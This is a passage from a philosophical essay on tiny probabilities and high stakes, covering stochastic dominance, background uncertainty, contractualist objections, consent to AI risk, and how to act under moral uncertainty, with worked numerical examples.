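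Barrett acknowledges that difference-making discounting can violate stochastic dominance. In the earlier example of the distant planet, someone who ignored 10% chances would choose the sure life, although the gamble gives a better distribution of happy lives across the world as a whole.

The rule can also lead people to accept a series of choices and then pay to undo them, because each choice changes what would happen otherwise. Suppose a government faces a 10% risk of extinction and can save 1,000 lives by accepting an extra risk of one in 10,000. It ignores the extra risk and accepts. The higher risk is now its starting point, so it accepts the next such offer too. After 1,000 bargains it has saved a million people and raised the risk of extinction to 20%, an increase that amounts to an expected loss of 800 million of today's lives. If someone then offers to cancel all the bargains together,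 the government will pay to do so, because ten percentage points are too many to ignore.

Discounters can also lose by learning more. In one of Barrett's examples, two boxes are either both "winners", with a probability of 10%, or both "losers". If they are winners, the risky box has an even chance of containing $1 million or nothing, and the safe box contains $1,000. If they are losers, the risky box contains $20 and the safe one $10. Someone who ignores chances of 5% values the risky box at $20 and the safe one at $109. But once they learn which kind the boxes are, they prefer the risky box either way. They would therefore pay to take the safe box before finding out, even though they could wait and still take it for free.

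Barrett replies that fanatics face a worse problem, because in St Petersburg games they will pay any finite sum to exchange a prize they have already won for another play. The comparison is less one-sided than Barrett suggests, because those games require an endless series of ever larger prizes, whereas a government could in practice accept a long series of small risks.

### Permitting more than one attitude

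*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) draws a different conclusion from the failures on both sides. It defends permissivism, the view that rationality allows a range of attitudes to extreme risks. Permissivism still rules out the most thorough position on each side: fanaticism without any limit, because of the St Petersburg trades, and always preferring sure improvements to small shifts in probability, because of the circle.

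Between these limits, people may use any bounded utility scale on which better outcomes get higher utility. A person can rationally set the ceiling so high that they agree with expected value in every choice they will ever face, and fund the extinction programme, or low enough that they prefer the 1,000 lives.

People may also leave some preferences unsettled. Someone might have no general view about whether 1,000 lives are better than a one-in-10,000 cut in extinction risk, and decide each case as it arises. To keep their choices from forming a cycle, they have to treat past choices as commitments. In the four-ticket lottery, a person who has exchanged A for B, B for C and C for D has to refuse E, because they have in effect ranked D at least as high as A, and A is better than E. They can therefore behave for a long time, but not forever, like someone who always prefers the sure improvement.

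Permissivism allows people to come closer to complete fanaticism than to its complete opposite. A person may rank the options on any finite list exactly by expected value, but not always by quantile discounting, because quantile discounting can produce a circular ranking even on a finite list.

This view has drawbacks too. Tarsney has to reject Anteriority, the main premise of the ticket argument for fanaticism. Opponents of fanaticism have to give up the belief that it is always irrational to take the googol gamble. And a government that asks whether to fund the programme or save the 1,000 people may learn only that either choice is rational. Tarsney thinks people have less freedom than this in practice, because uncertainty about the rest of the world often makes the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant.

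## How uncertainty about the rest of the world changes the choice

Permissivists, and people with bounded utility or a strong dislike of risk, may turn down a long shot in favour of a sure benefit. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that in practice they must often choose as if they maximised expected value. Most of what is good or bad in the universe is beyond anyone's influence, and nobody knows how much of it there is. Once people take this uncertainty into account, many gambles that looked optional become hard to justify refusing.

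### Better at every level

The argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose two tickets depend on the same coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and a losing ticket pays nothing.

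| Chance of winning | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| At least $0 | 100% | 100% |
| At least $1 | 50% | 50% |
| At least $2 | 0% | 50% |

The Tails ticket dominates the Heads ticket because, for any sum, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more. This is true even though the Heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads. Expected utility theory rules out choosing a dominated option on any scale where better outcomes score higher, and Buchak's risk-weighted theory also rules it out.

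By itself, the rule settles few choices. A 50% chance of saving 1,000 people doesn't dominate a 51% chance of saving ten, because the second gives a better chance of saving at least one person.

### Methuselah's box

In Tarsney's main illustration, Methuselah is the only being who will ever exist, and his life so far has been neither good nor bad. He can choose 100 happy years for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and a 90% chance of none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 150 years against 100, but neither option dominates, and either choice seems reasonable.

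Now suppose that after he chooses, a box will add a random number to his total of happy years. The number is as likely to be negative as positive, and half the time it is above 10,000 or below -10,000. If his total ends up negative, he will live that many years in misery. His chances are now as follows.

| Chance of a total of at least | Sure 100 years | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −10,000 years | 75.16% | 75.22% |
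| 0 | 50.32% | 50.47% |
| 100 | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| 10,000 | 25.16% | 25.26% |

The gamble gives him a better chance of reaching each level, including those not in the table. Before the box was introduced, he could choose the sure option because it guaranteed him 100 happy years. The sure option now guarantees nothing, and the gamble is slightly more likely to give him a total of at least 100 years.

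Someone who wants to make the world as good as possible is in a similar position. The box corresponds to background uncertainty, uncertainty about the value of everything a choice can't affect, such as the lives of past people and animals or of beings on distant planets. A donor who is certain to save one life still has no idea whether the total value of the world will be above or below any particular level.

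### Why a wide background helps the better gamble

Suppose we can either do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. We can draw our uncertainty about the rest of the world as a wide, hill-shaped curve whose height shows how probable each total number of lives is. Doing nothing leaves the curve where it is. The gamble replaces it with the sum of two half-height copies, one shifted right by two lives and the other shifted left by one. If the curve is thousands of lives wide, this sum is almost the same as the original curve moved very slightly to the right.

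The gamble can raise total value past any given level only if the background falls short of that level by two lives or less, and can lower it below that level only if the background exceeds it by less than one life. Since both results of the gamble are equally likely, it improves the chance of reaching the level if the background is more likely to fall in the two-life range below the level than in the one-life range above it. This is always the case when the background's probability distribution slopes gently.

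The slope also has to stay gentle far from the centre. A bell curve gets steeper relative to its height the further out it goes. If its standard deviation is 300 lives, the gamble raises the chance of reaching every level down to about 144 standard deviations below the average, and lowers it for levels below that. Such outcomes are too improbable to matter in practice, but dominance allows no exceptions. The argument therefore needs heavier tails, in which each further life lowers the probability by no more than some fixed proportion.

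Tarsney proves two theorems about such backgrounds:

- If one option has a higher expected value than another, it will dominate once the background is wide enough. A sufficient condition compares the option's expected advantages with its expected disadvantages. Their ratio must exceed the largest factor by which the height of the hill changes across the range of results at stake.
- For any fixed background, there is a probability below which even an unlimited prize can't make an option dominate, unless it would have dominated without the background.

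The following table shows both effects. The gamble now has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving either two people or 2,000. Each entry is the smallest chance of success that is enough.

| What the gamble has to achieve | Saves 2 | Saves 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher expected value than doing nothing | 25% | 0.025% |
| Dominance, if the background is 95% likely to be within 500 lives of its centre | 25.23% | 0.30% |
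| Dominance, if it is 95% likely to be within 500,000 lives | 25.0002% | 0.02515% |

With the narrower background, dominance requires almost exactly the same chance as expected value for the small prize, but a chance twelve times as high for the large one. Raising the prize from 2,000 lives to a trillion would hardly reduce the required chance of 0.30%. Widening the background a thousandfold removes nearly all of the difference between dominance and expected value.

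### How small a probability can be

There is a simple approximation for a choice between saving some lives for certain and a small chance of an astronomical prize. As *Exceeding Expectations* explains, the long shot dominates if its probability of success is greater than roughly

number of lives saved for certain ÷ spread of the background

where the spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

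To see why, suppose the spread is ten billion lives and the safe bet saves one. The background has a 50% chance of falling within that spread, so the chance that it falls within one life below a given level near the middle is about 0.5 in ten billion. The safe bet lifts the world past that level only in that case. The long shot does so if it succeeds and the background is anywhere below the level, and the probability of both is about half the long shot's chance of success. To be more likely than the safe bet to lift the world past the level, the long shot therefore needs a chance of success above about one in ten billion.

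A spread of ten billion lives is reasonable, because nobody knows how good past human lives were on average. If the middle half of someone's estimates of that average spans a tenth of the value of a good present-day life, the spread of the total for about 10¹¹ people is 10¹⁰ lives. Tarsney treats 10⁹ as a safe minimum. Including animals could make the spread far larger. More than 10²¹ vertebrates may have lived on Earth, and if each counts for a ten-thousandth of a person, together they count for as much as 10¹⁷ people. Their lives may have been good or bad on the whole.

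A long shot starts to dominate when the spread equals the number of lives saved for sure divided by the probability shift. The first two rows below use the invented AI safety programme from earlier and assume that bed nets save one life per $5,000. The other rows use Kosonen's estimates of what $10,000 would achieve.

| Long shot | Sure lives given up | Cut in extinction risk | Spread needed |
|---|---|---|---|
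| An $8 million career in the programme | 1,600 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 billion lives |
| $10,000 for the programme | 2 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 billion |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 2.5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 25 billion |
| $10,000 for pandemic prevention | 2.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 125 trillion |
| $10,000 for asteroid detection | 2.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 82,500 trillion |

Of the five options, only the career and the donation to the programme dominate bed nets when the spread is ten billion lives. All five do when it is 10¹⁷. If only one surviving future in 100 were astronomically valuable and the rest were worth almost nothing, every spread in the table would have to be 100 times larger.

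The last three spreads equal the numbers of future people that Kosonen's comparison required, because the expected value calculation also divides the sure lives by the probability shift to find how large the prize has to be. Dominance in effect caps the prize at roughly the spread of the background. Below the cap, dominance agrees closely with expected value, and above it a bigger prize makes almost no difference. With a spread of ten billion, the career and the first donation would still dominate even if survival were worth only the eight billion people alive today.

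The cap gives some protection against Pascal's mugger. In Bostrom's version, Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, and his wallet is worth one happy day. If a life has 20,000 happy days, a spread of ten billion lives is 2 × 10¹⁴ days, and the threshold is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The promise's probability is one-fiftieth of that threshold, so Pascal may keep his wallet however much the mugger offers.

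But if the spread is 10¹⁷ lives, the promised 10¹⁸ days fall well below the cap, and Pascal has to pay. Tarsney accepts that the theory may require some gambles that look absurd, but replies that we would then have learned that those gambles are right to take, because dominance is far more certain than our intuitions about tiny probabilities. That is a fair reply for a theory of choice, but anyone hoping to escape mugging by this route needs the background uncertainty to be fairly narrow. If the choice is between saving one life for certain and shifting a probability by 10⁻³⁰, the spread would have to exceed 10³⁰ lives before the gamble became required, which leaves more room to refuse.

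The same reasoning affects caution about bad futures. In the earlier example based on Pettigrew's argument, a miserable future scored −100, extinction 0 and a happy future 100, and someone following the cautious rule would oppose a programme that lowered extinction risk. If the probabilities of background values fall off exponentially, with a spread of 120 on that scale, the programme dominates and that person must support it. But if the happy future is worth 10¹⁶ lives, a spread of 120 corresponds to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ lives, so a cautious person who counts only past humans in the background could still oppose the programme.

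### Whether the background has the right shape

Tarsney gives several reasons to expect heavy tails. One is that thin tails would require a person to think it vastly more likely that the universe contains 18 trillion units of misery than 18 trillion and one, with no evidence to separate the two.

Another comes from the size of the universe, which has no known upper limit. Some astronomers start by assuming that, if the universe is finite, a size 1,000 times as large is only 100 times less likely. The expected size is then infinite. If the average life might be either good or bad, the expected value of the whole universe is undefined, much as Wilkinson found for the future. Stochastic dominance can still compare options, because it doesn't require adding up the total. If the universe is actually infinite, both methods need a new way to compare infinite amounts of value, and philosophers have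 not agreed on one.

The assumption of heavy tails is easy to accept, because even slight doubt about thin tails is enough to satisfy it. If someone is 99% sure of a bell curve and gives 1% to a heavier-tailed distribution, the heavier one determines the shape of their overall distribution far from the centre. But this makes an argument meant to avoid relying on tiny probabilities depend on how a person divides probability among possibilities they will never take seriously.

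The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. The theorems require that the background give no evidence about whether the long shot will succeed or how much it will achieve. But if intelligent life usually flourishes once it survives its early dangers, humanity's future and the rest of the universe are both probably very good. If it usually destroys itself, both are probably poor. A long shot that succeeds mainly in worlds that are already good does little to raise the chance that total value reaches even a low level, while saving a life for certain still raises that chance. Uncertainty about the value of digital minds has a similar effect, because it applies both here and on every other planet. Dominance can still hold despite these correlations, but meeting the simple threshold no longer guarantees it.

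### Why distant lives should matter to a choice here

The argument also assumes that value adds up across lives and that everyone counts equally, wherever and whenever they live. Someone who cares only about their own village faces much less background uncertainty, and so has more freedom to prefer a sure benefit. People who care about the whole world but also recognize promises and duties to friends have less freedom than they might expect, because even a promise that matters as much as saving ten lives is tiny compared with background uncertainty that spans ten billion lives.

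A donor might also follow Barrett's difference-making rule. Background uncertainty then no longer matters, and the donor is choosing between saving one life for certain and a gamble that will almost surely achieve nothing. This avoids the conclusion coherently, but the rule sometimes recommends dominated options, which is hard to reconcile with an impartial wish for the world to go well.

It remains odd that ignorance about other galaxies should settle how to spend $10,000 on Earth. If Methuselah could open his box before choosing, he would again be free to take the sure 100 years, whatever number he found, but while the box stays closed he has to take the gamble. Wilkinson's argument about ancient civilisations raised much the same problem for people who reject fanaticism, and here the problem arises for anyone who accepts dominance but not expected value. In practice nobody can open the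 box, because nobody will ever know the total value of the universe, so the required choice doesn't change. But someone who finds the reversal unacceptable has a reason to adopt expected value outright, since the gamble then is the better choice whether the box is open or closed.

Tarsney also defends the much bolder view that any option is rationally permissible unless another stochastically dominates it. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls this absurd and prefers to keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. The objection has force when the stakes are large compared with the background uncertainty, because the bolder view may then allow someone to choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. The case for long shots can be made without that view, using only the widely accepted rule against choosing a dominated option and wide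 enough background uncertainty that is independent of the choice.

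## Moral objections to letting extreme outcomes decide

The argument from background uncertainty depends on the assumption that value adds up across lives. Many moral philosophers reject that assumption, or think it is sometimes wrong to choose the option with the greatest total value. They could accept every probability and every estimate of the future's size in the calculation and still object to the result.

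### Claims that do not add up

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that during the World Cup final, a technician called Jones touches exposed wires in a transmitter room and can't free himself from very painful electric shocks. Turning off the power would save him but interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we should turn off the power however many millions are watching. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects. Each viewer would have a slight complaint about missing part of the match, but nobody bears all those losses together, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's.

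Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies this reasoning to charity. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.) A donation that slightly lowers the risk of extinction hardly changes any one person's chance of survival, so each person's claim to it is very weak. Very poor people have much stronger claims, because a donor can help them a great deal and with high confidence. A contractualist compares claims one pair at a time, so the number of people who would benefit from a lower extinction risk doesn't strengthen the case for the donation.

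Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) describes a philanthropist who can afford only one of two projects. A medical treatment would almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die. Research on AI security would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. In expectation, the research would save 50 lives and the treatment about ten.

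One way to measure a person's claim to help is by prospects, meaning how much an option improves that person's own chances. Each patient gains almost a whole life, while each citizen gains one chance in two million of avoiding death, so the patients' claims are far stronger. The other way is by results, where it matters that somebody will die, even if nobody can yet say who. The comparison then depends on whether people face separate risks or share one.

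| How to judge claims | Each citizen faces a separate risk | All citizens share one risk |
|---|---|---|
| By prospects | Treat the patients | Treat the patients |
| By results | Fund the research | Treat the patients |

If the citizens' risks were independent, about 100 citizens would die without the research and about 50 with it, and the philanthropist could justify the research by the 50 lives it would save. But an AI catastrophe would kill all the citizens or none of them. The research almost certainly saves nobody, so Curran reduces each citizen's claim to one two-millionth of its full strength. A higher starting risk would not change this, because the reduction depends only on how much the research lowers the probability of catastrophe.

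Less strict theories allow us to add up weaker claims if they are serious enough to be relevant to the stronger one. We might save ten people from paralysis instead of one from death, but we should not let someone die to prevent headaches, however many people would have them. Curran suggests that a harm is relevant only if a bystander could permissibly refuse to suffer it to save the other person. A man who sees a child choking across the road should cross, despite the tiny risk that a car will kill him. Tiny risks of death are therefore not relevant when someone else is almost certain to die.

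Larger risks may pass the relevance test. Most people would probably not blame a bystander for refusing to take a 1% chance of death to save a stranger. If so, when a programme would cut extinction risk from 10% to 9%, the claims of the eight billion people it would protect are relevant, and together they amount to 80 million lives in expectation. One career in that programme lowers each person's risk by only one in a million, which is closer to the risk of crossing the road. Someone who accepts the test could therefore support the programme as a whole but reject each of the careers that make it up.

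The strictest version, which never allows adding up different people's gains, is hard to believe when the stakes are high. Suppose humanity faces a 50% risk of extinction, and a government can either lower it to 10% or cure one patient who will otherwise die at once. The cure would raise the patient's chance of survival from zero to 50%, a gain of 50 percentage points. Lowering the extinction risk would raise everyone else's chance by only 40 points. On the strict view, the government should cure the patient and give up an expected 3.2 billion lives.

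Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, gives a less extreme counterexample. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing the ten million people in a city, and the money needed to protect them could instead cure one man. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but on the strict view the man has the stronger claim, whether we judge by prospects or by results. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept, but replies that governments should judge whole programmes by their results. If a government protects 3,000 places, each with a separate one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, it has a 95% chance of saving people in at least one of them.

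This reply is much weaker when applied to extinction risk. A programme that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% has a one in 100 chance of preventing extinction, however many projects it contains. Curran also admits that the reply has gaps. A disaster programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone still seems worth having, but each claim to it is weaker than a claim to certain rescue. And a useless project could count as justified because it belongs to a programme that works.

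Another way to defend the AI research is to count each of the 100 million deaths in full, add them up, and only then multiply by the probability. The research would then count for 50 lives, against ten for the alternative. Curran responds with the example of an air route over an island that has one inhabitant. If we compared the inhabitant's death with the passengers' convenience before allowing for how unlikely a crash is, no amount of convenience could justify the flights, and the same reasoning would rule out many other ordinary activities.

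The objection applies even when outcomes are certain. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, imagines that Lisa can spend $1 million either to save one life now or to fund a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over several centuries. Someone who refuses to add minor claims together should save the life, even if the foundation is certain to succeed.

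Extinction also raises the question of whether people who may never exist can have claims. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that such people can. Following Parfit, they say that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing, and that a possible person's claim may be weaker than an existing person's. But if we can't add claims together, even 10¹⁶ possible people add little to the case for preventing extinction, because each has only a minute chance of being born.

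Curran doesn't think the conflict clearly refutes either side. It still seems wrong to let one person die to spare a crowd some inconvenience, and at least permissible to guard against catastrophes. Curran suspects that no moral theory can consistently include both judgments.

### Who may take the risk

Judging people's claims by their prospects can also favour taking an enormous risk. Suppose launching a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life. The launch would raise the life expectancy of someone with 60 years left to 1,260 more years. It therefore improves the prospects of the young as well as the old, and nobody has a claim against it based on their prospects. Many people would still object to being exposed to this risk without being asked.

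In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is starting to open. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Häggström, writing shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, points out that its head, Sam Altman, had asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

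The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent. Beforehand, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, but they ended their written report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and nobody outside the project had any say. The people who made the decision did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

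Patients can refuse medical treatment. Giving everyone the same right over large technologies would let any one person stop a power station or a vaccine programme, and Häggström accepts that this would halt progress. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This standard is hard to meet, because voters choose parties for many reasons and one country's election can't authorise a risk to the rest of the world. But the difficulty of getting everyone's consent doesn't give a company the right to decide alone.

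A limit on acceptable risk also has to apply to the combined risk of all the choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes extinction, in return for protection against other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% by the thirty-fifth release.

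Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the study of existential risk has largely defined catastrophe as the loss of a vast amount of future value, a definition that builds in ethical assumptions most people don't share. Someone can vote to reduce the chance of extinction without agreeing to fill the galaxy with digital minds.

The strongest argument against requiring consent is that nobody consents to delay either. If superintelligence is like risky surgery, as in Bostrom's comparison, someone with a year to live might say that a cautious majority is condemning them to death. If everyone had a veto over both launching and waiting, neither would be allowed.

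Even so, most people think it takes a stronger justification to expose someone to a deadly risk than to leave them without a possible cure. Unlike one patient's surgery, a launch would also endanger everyone who preferred to wait. The survivors of a delay could still launch later, whereas extinction can't be undone. These are reasons to put the heavier burden of proof on those who want to launch, but they don't remove the complaint of the dying, which grows stronger with each extra year of waiting.

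### Whether extreme futures distract from present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are among the best-known critics who say that attention to extreme futures displaces concern for people AI harms today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy groups in the global North for trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring actual suffering, and mentions the misinformation that spread in Kenya before today's chatbots.

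Part of this charge is a prediction about psychology, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

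The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with the control group. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February (3,000 people) | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
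| | June (4,800) | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May (3,000) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

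If the headlines distracted people from present harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, though only one rise was statistically significant. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in May, but this fall narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

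The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short term. They did not measure the effect of years of news coverage, or how governments and foundations spend their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

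Some critics claim that warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their products look powerful and attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: the success of ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that talk of extinction could distract people from present harms if it concerned only imaginary future systems and explicitly played those harms down.

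Part of the charge is moral, and no survey can test it. As Heikkinen explains, Greaves and MacAskill think that if strong longtermism is true, we can often ignore short-term effects when deciding what to do. A funder could therefore be fully aware of a present injustice and still give nothing to correct it. If lowering extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth as much as saving 100 million lives, preventing almost any present harm is worth less.

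One objection is that not all duties are duties to do the most good. A company whose software wrongly denies people jobs or benefits owes those people a remedy, and funding research on extinction doesn't fulfill that duty. This objection applies where people have a specific complaint against someone, but it doesn't help a foundation that has wronged nobody decide how to divide its budget.

### Haste, lies and double-or-nothing bets

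Reasoning from large stakes can also seem to justify recklessness. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major funder of work on existential risk, about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play and keep playing. Expected value rises by 2% a round, so after ten rounds it is 22% higher, but there is a 99.9% chance that nothing is left.

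At Bankman-Fried's fraud trial in 2023, his former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into utilitarianism, and that the only rule that mattered to him was to maximise utility. The jury convicted him. The case shows that someone with great power over other people's money could hold such views sincerely enough to state them in public. It doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the crime, since many people commit fraud without any philosophical motive.

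Others have used expected benefits to argue for developing AI despite the danger. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker counts only the preferences of people alive now and treats extinction as one risk among many. Decker concludes that "we must develop AGI" (AI with general abilities like a person's). *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept an even higher risk. Bostrom, by contrast, used the total view in 2003 to argue for putting safety ahead of speed.

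*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. If the public voted to keep humans in control, employees who thought human control would forfeit most of the future's value might still release an AI that could take over. The commentary cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

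That estimate is one person's impression, and the commentary gives no example of an employee acting on such a belief. Much of its evidence consists of friendships, marriages and shared links to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), which are a poor guide to what anyone would do. The conflict of values it describes is real, however, because on the total view enough happy AIs could outweigh the loss of every human being.

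Defenders of expected value usually reply that such reasoning leaves out side effects. Suppose a researcher could falsify an experiment to frighten a government into regulation that would lower extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points. If there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the fraud, and the scandal would raise the risk by 0.2 points, the expected harm is 0.02 points, so the fraud increases the expected risk overall. Many real cases are probably like this, because trust is valuable and people who break rules tend to underestimate their chance of being caught. But if the chance of exposure were 4%, the expected harm would be 0.008 points, and the fraud would reduce the expected risk overall.

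A moral constraint forbids an act even when the act would do more good. But most people allow exceptions, such as lying to a murderer to save ten lives. Greaves and MacAskill rely on this when they argue that constraints no longer hold if the stakes are high enough. Heikkinen thinks this principle is the deepest conflict between longtermism and theories that restrict adding up different people's claims.

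The principle is especially dangerous if we measure the stakes by expected value. In Balfour's story, buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation but almost certainly saves nobody. If saving ten lives can justify a lie, then by this measure a tiny chance of saving many more could justify one too. A more sensible exception would allow a lie only if it had a good chance of saving people, as a lie to the murderer does. Someone can accept this constraint and still use expected value to choose among honest ways of reducing extinction risk.

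### When several moral theories might be right

Few people are certain which of these objections are correct. A natural response is to give each moral theory a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value across all of them. Theories with the largest stakes then tend to decide the result.

Suppose someone has 95% credence in a theory on which a health project is better than an AI safety project by 1 unit, and 5% credence in a theory on which the safety project is better by 1,000 units. The expected gain from choosing health is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and from choosing safety it is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Safety would still have the higher expected gain if the person's credence in the second theory were only about 0.1%.

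Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, extends this to tiny probabilities with three prizes:

- A: 50,000 units of value if value has a ceiling.
- B: 10 billion units if value has no ceiling.
- C: a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if value has no ceiling.

If the two theories are equally likely, B seems better than A because the prize is larger. C has a higher expected value than B, so C must also be better than A. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that someone unsure about fanaticism should mostly act like a fanatic.

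A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objects that the argument assumes all moral theories measure value in the same unit. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we only need to judge that some outcome on one theory is better than some outcome on another. But that judgement requires a comparison between theories, and neither theory provides one. The earlier example of the safer and riskier futures had the same problem, because changing how the theories' scales compared reversed the result.

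Some people therefore normalise the stakes, adjusting each theory's scale so that the gap between its best and worst options is 1. The health project then scores 0.95 and the safety project 0.05. This stops a theory from winning just because its numbers are large, but it also removes the effect of stakes that really are large. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the answer. If a reckless project is added that scores 99 below the safety project on the 95% theory and the same as health on the other, the difference between health and safety becomes a hundredth of the 95% theory's range. Health's weighted advantage on that theory falls to 0.0095, so safety wins with its advantage of 0.05 on the other.

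Setting the scale by every choice a person might ever face would avoid that reversal. Suppose 1 unit is 1% of everything at stake on the theory with 95% credence, and 1,000 units is 10% of everything at stake on the other theory. Health then scores 0.0095 (0.95 × 1%) and safety scores 0.005 (0.05 × 10%). Health wins, but it would lose if credence in the high-stakes theory rose above about 9%. However, nobody can list all the choices a person might face.

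A moral parliament replaces the sum with imaginary delegates, who get seats in proportion to a person's credence in each theory. If 95 delegates favor health and five favor safety, health wins a simple vote. If the delegates can bargain over many decisions, the five might give up their votes on everything else in return for one safety project they consider vital. The five could also decide the outcome if the other 95 seats were split 48 to 47 between two rival theories. Bostrom suggests that the person-affecting view may be one group of delegates, which would give his case for an early launch some influence without letting it settle the matter.

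The simplest remedy is to spend 95% of the money on health and 5% on safety. If both projects can use any amount equally well, this split is worth about 3.4 under the original calculation (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 50), compared with 50 for spending everything on safety.

| Method | Health project | Safety project | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value on a shared scale | 0.95 | 50 | Safety |
| Equal stakes for each theory | 0.95 | 0.05 | Health |
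| Parliament with a simple vote | 95 seats | 5 seats | Health, unless the delegates bargain |
| Divided budget | 95% of the money | 5% of the money | Both |

Someone who trusts the shared scale will think the divided budget wastes 93% of the possible value, while others can see it as a fair way to respect theories that have no common unit. Dividing the money also suits a foundation better than a similar division suits the largest decisions about AI, because a government can fund two projects at once but can't partly launch a superintelligence.

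The problem could return if we are uncertain which method to use. With 5% credence in the shared scale and 95% in equal stakes, adding up the raw scores weighted by credence would give safety 2.5 from the shared scale alone, and safety would win again. But adding the scores assumes that they are comparable across methods, and anyone who rejects the shared scale has good reason to deny that.

There can also be high stakes on both sides. If we add a 4% credence in a theory on which the safety project is 2,000 units worse than health, perhaps because survival would spread terrible suffering, that theory contributes −80, which outweighs the 50 in favour of safety. Someone might even count it as infinitely wrong to break an absolute ban on risking people's lives without their consent. If a small credence in an infinitely good future is enough to settle the choice, a small credence in that ban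 should be enough too, and expected value can't determine which of them wins.
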